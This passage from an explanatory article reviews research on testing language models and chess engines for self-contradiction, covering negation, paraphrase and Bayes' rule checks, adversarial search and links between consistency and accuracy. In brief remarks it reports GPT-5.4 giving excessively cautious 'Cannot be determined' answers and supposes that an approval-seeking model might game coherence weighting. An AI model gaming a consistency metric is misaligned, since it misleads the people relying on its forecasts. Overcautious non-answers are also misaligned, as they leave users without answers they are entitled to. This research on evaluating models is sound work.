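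The two metrics can still disagree. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses both to compare a model before and after further training. In the check on the limits for "A or B", the average arbitrage score fell from 0.022 to 0.019, while the noise-based score rose from 0.094 to 0.120. This could happen if training removed a few extreme contradictions and added many moderate ones. A claim that a model has become a few per cent more consistent may therefore depend on which metric is used.

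### When the check is at fault

A violation proves an error only if the questions are related as the rule requires. A sample question from Paleka and colleagues shows how easily this condition can fail. The title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but the resolution terms count any landing up to 31 December 2030. If someone wrote the negation from the title, it would resolve as yes if nobody had landed by the end of 2029. A landing in June 2030 would then make both questions resolve as yes. The correct probabilities would therefore add up to more than 100%, and a model that correctly accounted for the terms would fail the check.

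Testers can fix this by comparing the full resolution terms, as the logic filter should, and not only the titles. They could also avoid rewriting the terms by repeating the original questions in full and stating how to combine them. Paleka and colleagues considered this for combined questions but decided against it, partly because models might behave differently with such an unnatural format.

Paraphrases can shift in meaning too. Fluri and colleagues checked theirs by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones. One of their examples has four versions of a question about armed conflict between the United States and China. Three specify at least 100 deaths, and the other specifies at least 100 casualties. Casualties can include the wounded, so a model could correctly give that version a higher probability. A tester who notices this can discard the version or use it in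 a consequence check, since at least 100 deaths imply at least 100 casualties.

#### Questions that invite a yes

Negated questions can also be ambiguous, a problem that Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) measured in 29 models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They wrote 14,320 yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences containing words like "probably" and "might". For example, they told a model that Savir must be at the party, and asked whether it was not correct that he would probably be there. The literal answer is no, but in conversation "Is it not correct that…?" often invites the listener to agree, and someone who replied yes would mean that Savir probably will be there.

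The models answered 33.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" instead of "not correct" or "not valid". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 84.5% of the questions with "not" and to 23.5% of the others, although the right answers were the same. If a model answers yes to both "Is it correct?" and "Is it not correct?", it may have interpreted the second question as most people would, as another way of asking the first.

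Hasan and colleagues recommend the more neutral pair "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?". Accuracy still fell from 71.0% to 58.4% between these two, but this was the smallest drop of any pair they tried. With "Does it follow…?" and "Does it not follow…?", it fell from 67.7% to 29.2%. They turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the gaps might be smaller for models that reason before answering. In forecasting, a tester can often avoid the word "not", as in the Senate example, where the negation of "more than half" is "half or fewer".

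Hasan and colleagues also found that many models favoured yes or no whatever the question. A model that always says yes would pass every paraphrase check on yes-or-no questions and fail every negation check, whether or not it understood the subject. Where the answers are known, as in these logic problems, they therefore measure accuracy separately on questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no, and report the lower of the two.

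Sometimes a model misreads the negation. Fluri and colleagues traced many of the largest violations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to such slips. In some cases the model understood the negated question but reported the probability of the original event. These mistakes would matter to a user, but they are errors of reading or reporting rather than signs of conflicting forecasts. Testers can often tell which problem occurred from the model's written reasoning.

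#### Randomness and pooled answers

Setting a model's temperature to zero reduces the randomness in its answers, but answers from OpenAI's models still varied slightly at that setting. Fluri and colleagues therefore asked each question three times at temperature zero, or six times at a higher temperature, and used the median answer.

The paraphrase check compares the highest and lowest probabilities that a model gives to four versions of a question, and counts a gap above 0.2 as a strong violation. To see how much randomness remained, they ran a control in which they gave GPT-3.5-turbo one version four times, word for word. The number of answers had to match because the gap tends to grow with it. About 6% of the control tests produced a strong violation, compared with about 30% of the tests with real paraphrases. Randomness could thus explain less than 20% of the strong violations, and the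 change of wording presumably explains most of the rest.

The control covered only one model and one rule, so testers need to repeat it for other models and rules. The 6% still matters, because a person who asks once gets one random answer. Fluri and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a model for important decisions if randomness alone often makes it contradict itself. Rounding is a smaller source of error. The models they tested tended to answer in multiples of 5%, which by itself can produce gaps of up to 0.05.

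Pooling answers can create contradictions as well as hide them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that a model may switch between several coherent rankings. Suppose it ranks three policies A, B, C on one run, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two runs out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each run is consistent. It is well known that a group of consistent voters can have inconsistent majorities in the same way. The paper uses a statistical model to recover the separate rankings from the pooled choices. Switching between rankings is still a kind of inconsistency, but the problem is that the language model has no settled preference, so users will get different advice on different occasions.

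#### Forecasts that change the outcome

None of these remedies helps when a forecast affects the event it is about. If a bank's customers trust a model's forecast that the bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. More than one forecast could then be correct if people believed it. Fluri and colleagues say their checks do not yet account for this, because the checks treat each question as if the answer had no effect on the world.

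### Searching for violations

Most of the tests described so far use random search, in which the tester draws questions or positions from a large collection and counts the failures. If the collection resembles the questions people will ask, the tester can estimate how often the model will contradict itself in use.

Random search is a poor way to find rare failures. If one test in 10,000 reveals a serious contradiction, a tester who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Even 30,000 tests without a contradiction would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 10,000. Strong chess engines already make their worst errors about this rarely, and Fluri and colleagues expect the same of other models as they improve.

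Adversarial search uses each result to choose the next test. For chess, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 1,000 random positions and has the engine evaluate each one and its copy rotated by 180 degrees. The positions with the largest differences between the two evaluations are the most likely to survive. The program then exchanges pieces between pairs of surviving positions, makes small random changes such as moving a piece to an empty square, and has the engine evaluate the results. After at most 20 generations, it starts again with new positions. The method uses only the engine's evaluations, not its internal workings. For the same number of positions, it found up to nine times as many severe violations as random search, though fewer small ones.

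Testers with access to a model's internals can search for inconsistencies more directly. Fluri and colleagues tried this on a small language model that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The model gives each fact an attention weight, which indicates roughly how much the fact contributes to the decision. Paraphrasing the fact with the highest weight changed the decision far more often than paraphrasing a fact chosen at random. For most commercial models, only the developer can use this method, but anyone who can put questions to a model can run an adversarial search.

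Both kinds of targeted search look for the worst cases, so they do not show how common violations are in ordinary use. They are better suited to finding out whether serious violations exist at all, which matters for a model that will answer millions of questions or that somebody may try to mislead.

Searching for failures is harder when questions are in words, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning, whereas a rotated chessboard is always equivalent to the original. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second model to write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. This would also tend to select faulty checks, because even a perfect forecaster can appear badly inconsistent when two questions have mismatched resolution terms. People would therefore need to examine the most striking results most carefully. It would also help if the second model were not a copy of the one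 under test. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write some of the questions they tested it on. They regard its failures on those questions as genuine, but warn that it may have passed some only because they resembled its own output.

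## What contradictions have been found in strong models?

Chess engines are better than people at chess, and anyone who knows the rules can verify the consistency checks. Leela Chess Zero, the main engine in the tests by Fluri and colleagues, evaluates positions using a neural network and look-ahead search. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. How far it looks ahead depends on the number of search nodes, which is roughly how many positions it examines before answering. The main tests used 400 nodes.

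Three of the checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from games between masters. The check on rotations and reflections used 200,000 random positions with eight pieces each. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
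| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| White and Black exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Most of the gaps are too small to matter. Large ones are rare, but in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), turning the board changed the evaluation by more than half the difference between a draw and a win. The rates in the top row are high partly because the researchers compared several versions of each position and recorded the largest gap. The positions in that row also rarely occur in real games, so Leela has had little training on them.

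One of the most striking failures came from a master game. Leela, playing Black, recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the researchers played that move, Leela gave Black a 0% chance, because the move was a blunder that let White go for checkmate. Both evaluations used the same engine and the same number of nodes. The second search presumably found the danger because it started one move later. The contradiction shows that one of the two estimates was badly wrong, even without a stronger engine to check them.

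### More search and targeted search

Letting the engine search more reduces the contradictions slowly. When Fluri and colleagues raised the number of nodes eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, recommended-move gaps above 0.05 fell by a factor of three, from 19.5% of positions to 6.5%, and gaps above 0.25 fell by a factor of about seven, from 0.2% to 0.03%. They found no recommended-move gaps above 0.75 with 1,600 or more nodes.

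Fluri and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm against Leela with 1,600 nodes, using the check on rotated boards. About five of 50,000 random positions (0.01%) had a gap above 0.75. Three runs of the algorithm, each limited to 50,000 positions, found such gaps in roughly 45, 100 and 40 positions (0.09%, 0.2% and 0.08%).

A chess player who read the paper objected that Leela might not be superhuman at these settings. In one of the published examples, the player's own copy of Leela found the winning move in both versions of the position after searching about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. One of the researchers replied with published estimates that rated a 2021 version of Leela at about 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000. No person has ever reached 2,900. Contributors to Leela also thought recent versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. The player then agreed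 that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes. The player's example still shows that a few more seconds of search can correct a particular error, but a user has to know which positions need the extra time.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by experts. The researchers adjusted the search until each version scored about half the points in a long match against Leela, so all three engines were about equally strong. Even so, the neural version had recommended-move gaps above 0.25 in 5.1% of positions, and the version with handwritten rules in only 1.6%. (Leela's rates are not comparable with these, because Stockfish gives extreme evaluations more readily.)

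The difference probably comes from how much each version searches. The handwritten version needed about 50 times as many nodes as the neural one to play equally well. When the researchers limited it to the same number of nodes as the neural version, its rate of gaps above 0.25 on rotated and reflected boards rose from 1.2% to 12.4%. Two systems can therefore play equally well overall but contradict themselves at different rates.

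### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues put 380 sets of questions to the language models GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo. The models were not superhuman forecasters, and they contradicted themselves far more often than the chess engines did. The table gives the share of sets with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
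|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule connects four forecasts. The probability that a party wins the presidency, times the probability that it wins the popular vote if it wins the presidency, is the probability of both. Starting from the popular vote must give the same result, so

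p(A) × p(B if A) = p(B) × p(A if B)

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three checks but not clearly better on this one. The percentages in the last row correspond to 35 and 30 sets out of 51, and chance could easily produce that difference. When the researchers repeated the test with more randomness in the answers, GPT-4 did worse, with 38 strong violations to GPT-3.5-turbo's 33. They concluded that more complicated checks might still expose failures in much better models.

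GPT-4's results on Bayes' rule and negation aren't directly comparable, so the fivefold difference in the table doesn't mean that it was five times as inconsistent on Bayes' rule. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. Suppose a model gives A and B 50% each, B an 80% chance if A happens, and A a 70% chance if B happens. The products are 0.40 and 0.35, which counts as a strong violation. On the negation check, the probabilities of an event and its negation would have to add up to less than 80% or more than 120% to count as one.

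The bail test produced fewer contradictions. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a defendant but granted it to an otherwise identical defendant with a worse criminal record. This contradiction requires a refusal, so the rate among defendants who were refused bail was probably higher. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the simple records, which contain only a few items. A model can judge such records consistently by applying a simple rule, even if the rule is bad.

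Longer legal texts gave more opportunities for contradictions. In the test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, paraphrasing a random fact reversed the small model's prediction only when the prediction was close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact with the most attention weight reversed half of the predictions of no human rights violation, but only 7% of the predictions of a violation.

### A reasoning model in late 2024

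OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows how often it failed the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues, scored with the arbitrage metric.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| And/or | 65% | 57% |
| Limits on "A and B" | 24% | 23% |
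| Limits on "A or B" | 48% | 48% |
| "A or B" split into two parts | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% |
| Conditional probability, three events | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |

These rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4. The threshold for a failure was about twice as strict for o1-mini, even for probabilities near 50%, and the questions were different. But some of the failures were more than marginal. The average score on negation was 0.07 to 0.08, and a model that gives 50% to an event and 75% to its negation scores 0.07.

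The consequence check and the limits on "A and B" had the lowest failure rates, probably because they allow a range of answers. A forecaster who guessed at random would satisfy p(A) ≤ p(B) about half the time, but would almost never give two probabilities that add up to exactly 100%. The 18% failure rate on the consequence check is therefore less impressive than it seems when compared with the 52% rate on negation.

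Training a model to forecast can make it more consistent on some rules and less consistent on others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, further training on forecasting questions lowered the average arbitrage score (lower is more consistent) of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by two thirds on the consequence check and by a third on paraphrases, but raised it from 0.043 to 0.063 on negation.

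### Rewording and negation in 2026

Tests from 2026 show that newer models still make mistakes with negation, but how often depends heavily on the wording. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 simple logic questions and four reformulations of each. For example, one reformulation of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" puts three negations in front of the statement, which changes the right answer to no.

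OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of the families. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy on the base questions but got all five right in only 60.3% of the families. Part of this drop would be expected even if errors were independent, since a model that answered each version correctly 97% of the time would then get all five right only 86% of the time. But GPT-5.4's errors were unevenly spread. It failed half of the 50 families with nested negations and none of the families about De Morgan's laws, which relate "not (A and B)" to "not A or not B".

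With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 got 94% of the nested-negation families right. But its overall score stayed at 86.6%, because its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% of families to 20%. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in this category, which Gu and Chen describe as excessive caution.

The measure counts a family of questions as consistent only if every answer is correct. A model that replied "Cannot be determined" to all five versions would not contradict itself, but would still fail. The fall to 20% is therefore partly a loss of accuracy. It also includes real contradictions, since the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions but to 38 of the 50 double negations.

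Models contradict themselves more crudely when a question asks for a name instead of a yes or no. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" to both must be wrong once, and a tester can tell this without knowing anything about Spain. When models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

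The filter checked the questions for grammar and clear meaning, but not for whether they sounded natural. Hardly anyone would ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. This could explain some of the repeated answers, much as conversational habit could explain the answers to "Is it not correct…?" in the tests by Hasan and colleagues.

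Evidence from inside four open models suggests a processing fault as well. Yoon and colleagues found that a negation weakens the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that favour a particular alternative, such as Paris. When the support for "Madrid" is strong, the weakening may not be enough to stop the model from repeating it. This fits another of their results, that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, even though knowing the capital of Spain ought to make it easier to name a city that isn't the capital.

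#### Do "true" and "false" add up to one?

Models also give incompatible probabilities to opposite claims that don't contain the word "not", so that word cannot be the whole problem. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested three small open models in simulations of how opinions spread. Each simulated person sees a claim, their own previous probability for it and their neighbours' probabilities, and then reports a new one. The researchers replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p, which leaves the information unchanged. The probabilities reported for the claim and its opposite should therefore add up to 1.

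Qwen3-4B's reports added up to 1.18 on average over 2,304 situations from a running simulation. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the sums averaged 1.19. Sums above and below 1 partly cancelled out in that average, so the typical error was larger, with an average distance from 1 of 0.33.

Imel and Qi then wrote 24 small scenarios with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. All three models still gave incompatible probabilities to "the token is red" and "the token is blue". The discrepancies were two to ten times as large as those between paraphrases. Wording the second outcome with an explicit "not" made the discrepancies larger for two models and smaller for the third. Averaging over 80 answers to each question did not remove them, so they were not just noise.

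When Qwen3-4B was given the evidence about which outcome had occurred, 215 of its 288 pairs added up to exactly 1. All three models are also tiny by 2026 standards, at about three or four billion parameters, so the sum of 1.18 is weak evidence of what a leading model would do.

### Can larger models be less consistent?

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were less consistent than smaller ones on some rules, contrary to what one would expect. They tested base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which had learned to predict the next word but had no further training to answer questions.

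One rule was that if "dog" is an acceptable way to complete "A Golden Retriever is a…", then "mammal" must be acceptable too. The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models passed about 80% of these checks, while the 12-billion-parameter version passed 45%. Pass rates also fell with size for Meta's Llama models, from 69% to 50%, and for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 83% to 64%. Models of every size did poorly on negation, passing between 16% and 23% of the checks.

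The decline on implication depends on how the researchers score it. They use the model's next-word probabilities to estimate the probability that each word is acceptable, then calculate the probability that the rule holds as if the two words were independent. The model passes if the result exceeds 75%, which is what it would get if each word's acceptability were a coin flip. A small model that knows little about dogs might give each word a 20% chance of being acceptable. The rule fails only if "dog" is acceptable and "mammal" is not, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so the model passes with 84%. A larger model that gives "dog" 90% and "mammal" 50% gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% and fails, although it knows more.

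The larger model might give "mammal" a lower probability because people seldom describe a golden retriever that way. If so, the model correctly predicts how people write, and the number is not its estimate of whether the dog is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Their result is better evidence that a rule about truth can fail when testers apply it to word predictions.

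### Forecasts that have to fit together

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar showed 15 models 60 days of past stock returns and asked, in separate queries, how likely the next trading day's return was to fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. In one of the less coherent sets of answers, a model gave 40.0% to a small fall, 38.3% to a small rise, and 81.7% to either. The last figure should have been 78.3%, the sum of the first two.

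The score is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. If the probabilities are changed as little as possible to make the set coherent, the score also equals the largest change to any one of them. The average score was about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' scores differed by up to a factor of 100, although their forecasts were about equally accurate, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

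Even GPT-OSS-120B did worse when its forecasts had to fit together across two stocks. Adding questions about both stocks at once raised its average score, where higher is worse, by 0.24 points, which is more than its average on the basic questions. Adding questions can never lower this score, so the number of questions might explain some of the increase. But scores were also worse on sets with more logical connections when the number of questions was the same.

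#### The newest models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), from October, is the most recent test of leading models. It uses the expected-evidence rule, but the model must first work out something that its instructions don't state. For example, the model receives several reports about an event and the past record of the source behind one of them. If it gives the source a 70% chance of being careful, and the event a 90% chance if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless, its overall probability for the event should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. The model gives each of these probabilities in a separate conversation.

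Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50% and less towards 0% or 100%. To separate noise from persistent contradictions, he asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained across all three.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
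| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

(The second column can exceed the first because it comes from a subset of the questions and gives more weight to large gaps.)

The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average, and by half a point or less on a typical question, but the estimates are too uncertain to say which is better on this measure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scattered around a consistent value as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce its gap. Gemini's contradictions mostly remained after rewording. The gap that remained across rewordings was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini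 and Haiku.

The gaps were close to zero on invented problems that stated every probability, where no model averaged more than 0.055. They were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the records described the sources only in words, such as "usually" reliable. On those problems, Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80, enough to move a 50% forecast to 65% and 69% respectively. Vague wording alone did not cause this, since the same two models averaged only about 0.1 on problems that described the symptoms of a single fault in words.

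In Potash's test, Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200 tokens of reasoning per answer but were less consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which used 400 to 500. The test covers only 95 shared problems, and each comes with all the evidence the model needs. Forecasts about elections or wars leave more room for a model to consider different facts each time.

### Which contradictions fade

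These studies used different questions and thresholds, so their failure rates do not form a single trend. Models have improved most clearly on simple rules in plain wording. In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated the negation rule in more than half of the tests. In Potash's test, the leading models almost always gave probabilities that added up to 1, whether for an event and its negation or for a full list of possibilities. Models still make mistakes on unusual negations, and more reasoning can make their answers more consistent on one kind of question but less consistent on another.

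Contradictions have lasted longer under rules that connect several separate judgements. Bayes' rule was the check on which GPT-4 did not clearly improve, and in 2026 the remaining gaps appear mainly where a model has to infer something and then combine the result with other estimates. The model gives each answer without seeing the others, and an error in any one of them can break the rule. For the best models, these gaps are now small enough that they would rarely change a decision.

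That applies only to ordinary questions, however. The 2026 studies used fixed sets of questions and did not search for the worst cases, whereas the genetic algorithm in chess did. One result suggests that such a search would succeed. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models on stock returns, but its incoherence rose up to tenfold when Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant details to its instructions.

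## Are more consistent models more accurate?

Consistency checks would be especially useful if they could show which of several models forecasts best before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues tested whether they can by asking models about events that had already happened, but only after the models' training data ended. They used those of their questions that came from forecasting websites and news articles and had outcomes that became known between May and August 2024.

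They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Each combination counted as one forecaster. They then measured the correlation between the forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlations for the arbitrage metric.

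| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A or B" split into two parts | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
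| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the two conditional rules correlates strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, but consistency with negation doesn't. On the news questions, the forecasters that obeyed negation better were, if anything, less accurate. This may be because a forecaster can satisfy negation without knowing much about the event, whereas the conditional rules require it to judge how events are related. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the expected evidence rule also requires such judgements, and consistency with it hardly correlates with accuracy.

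Most of these figures are also imprecise because there were so few forecasters. With a dozen independent forecasters, for example, a measured correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and −0.36 would be compatible with zero. The correlations also depend on the metric. On the questions from forecasting sites, the correlation for expected evidence is 0.20 using the arbitrage metric and 0.77 using the noise-based one. The result for conditional probability is much harder to dismiss, since the correlation is at least 0.69 for both metrics on both sets of questions.

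### Is it only general ability?

A more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, even if neither quality contributes to the other. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier score with the forecasters' error rates on college subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on those from news articles. The correlations for all the consistency checks together were higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

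Consistency on the conditional probability check correlated with accuracy much more strongly than MMLU scores did. If consistency and accuracy were related only through the ability that MMLU measures, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with MMLU, so it could be no higher than 0.55 on the first set of questions. The measured correlation was 0.92. This suggests that the conditional check measures something that MMLU misses. This could still be general ability, because MMLU measures it imperfectly and the researchers had only approximate MMLU scores for some forecasters.

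A better test would compare models that are equally capable but differ in consistency. *Dutch Books for Language Models* comes closest, since its models differed widely in coherence but were about equally accurate. But the models were predicting the next day's stock returns, which hardly anyone can do, so they had little room to differ in accuracy.

Someone who only wants to choose a model may not care why more consistent models tend to be more accurate, as long as the pattern holds. Nobody knows yet whether it holds for forecasts about the distant future. Paleka and colleagues have published a benchmark of 3,000 sets of related questions, built from 900 AI-written questions about events up to 2028. Testers can measure a model's consistency on it now and compare that with the model's accuracy once the outcomes are known.

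*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used this benchmark to test the reverse, whether training a model on forecasting questions makes it more consistent. The training lowered the average arbitrage score by 15% overall and by 75% for the limits on "A and B", but negation got worse. The overall improvement on the noise-based metric was only 4%.

### Which of a model's answers to trust

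Consistency may also help sort a single model's answers. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added a sentence before each question that was on the same topic but did not help answer it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they told the model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers with the added sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the two sets differed.

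They compared this measure with three others on six benchmarks. The table shows how often each measure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, averaged over 16 models. Random ranking would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Added context | Same question repeated | Paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
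| Writing code | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

All three kinds of consistency predicted accuracy better than the models' stated confidence, which was almost useless. On the statistics questions, however, even the best measure was only slightly better than guessing.

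None of these measures can detect an error that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counted such errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. For example, if a small model makes 20 varying errors and 10 consistent ones, a consistency check misses one third of its errors. If a large model makes 5 varying errors and 10 consistent ones, the check misses two thirds, even though the large model is right more often.

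Popular misconceptions are a likely source of consistent errors. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common false beliefs.

### Coherent people

*How generalizable is good judgment?* reports that most studies found only a weak connection between how coherent people's judgements are and how accurate they are. Yet giving more weight to people whose judgements are more coherent has improved the accuracy of a group's combined forecasts by more than 30%.

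In this method, each person answers several related questions, and the incoherence of their answers determines how much their forecast counts. In 2013, *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* applied it to yes-or-no events. Researchers can also adjust each person's probabilities to make them coherent before combining them. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* tested both the weighting and the adjustment in an experiment.

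A weak connection between coherence and accuracy can still be useful. Coherence may not reveal which of the careful forecasters is best, but it can help to identify the careless ones, and removing them can improve a group's average. Suppose ten people forecast an event that later happens. Five of them have thought about it and say 80%, and the other five answer carelessly, with forecasts that average 50%. The group's average is 65%, which has a squared error of 0.12. Without the careless five, the average would be 80%, with an error of 0.04.

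The method works as long as people aren't trying to look coherent. Anyone who knew how the weights were set could make their answers coherent without learning anything about the event, and a model that seeks approval might learn to do the same.

### Making consistency the target

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could improve its consistency score without becoming more accurate. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

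Fluri and colleagues tested a mild version of this in 2023 by changing only the instructions. They told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to first write the opposite of the question, then answer both questions together. The model then considers the same pair of questions whether it is asked about the event or its negation, so its two answers should agree more often. Separately, they told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that. The table shows the share of tests with strong violations.

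| Model and instructions | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, answer the opposite too | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, answer the opposite too | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

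Answering the opposite question reduced GPT-4's strong violations of negation from 19 to 5 out of 175. Its paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104, which could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5-turbo's also rose, from 32 to 43. Rewriting questions in a standard form did not clearly help with paraphrases, partly because the models did not always rewrite different versions of a question in the same way. On Bayes' rule, one model got worse and the other got better. The instructions therefore helped with negation, the rule they were written for, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

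#### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tried a more systematic method. The bettor in the arbitrage metric moves a model's contradictory prices to coherent ones, which can serve as new forecasts. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, writes a related question, asks a model both questions, calculates the coherent prices, and returns the price for the original question. If the model gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to not-A, the program forecasts 0.449 for A.

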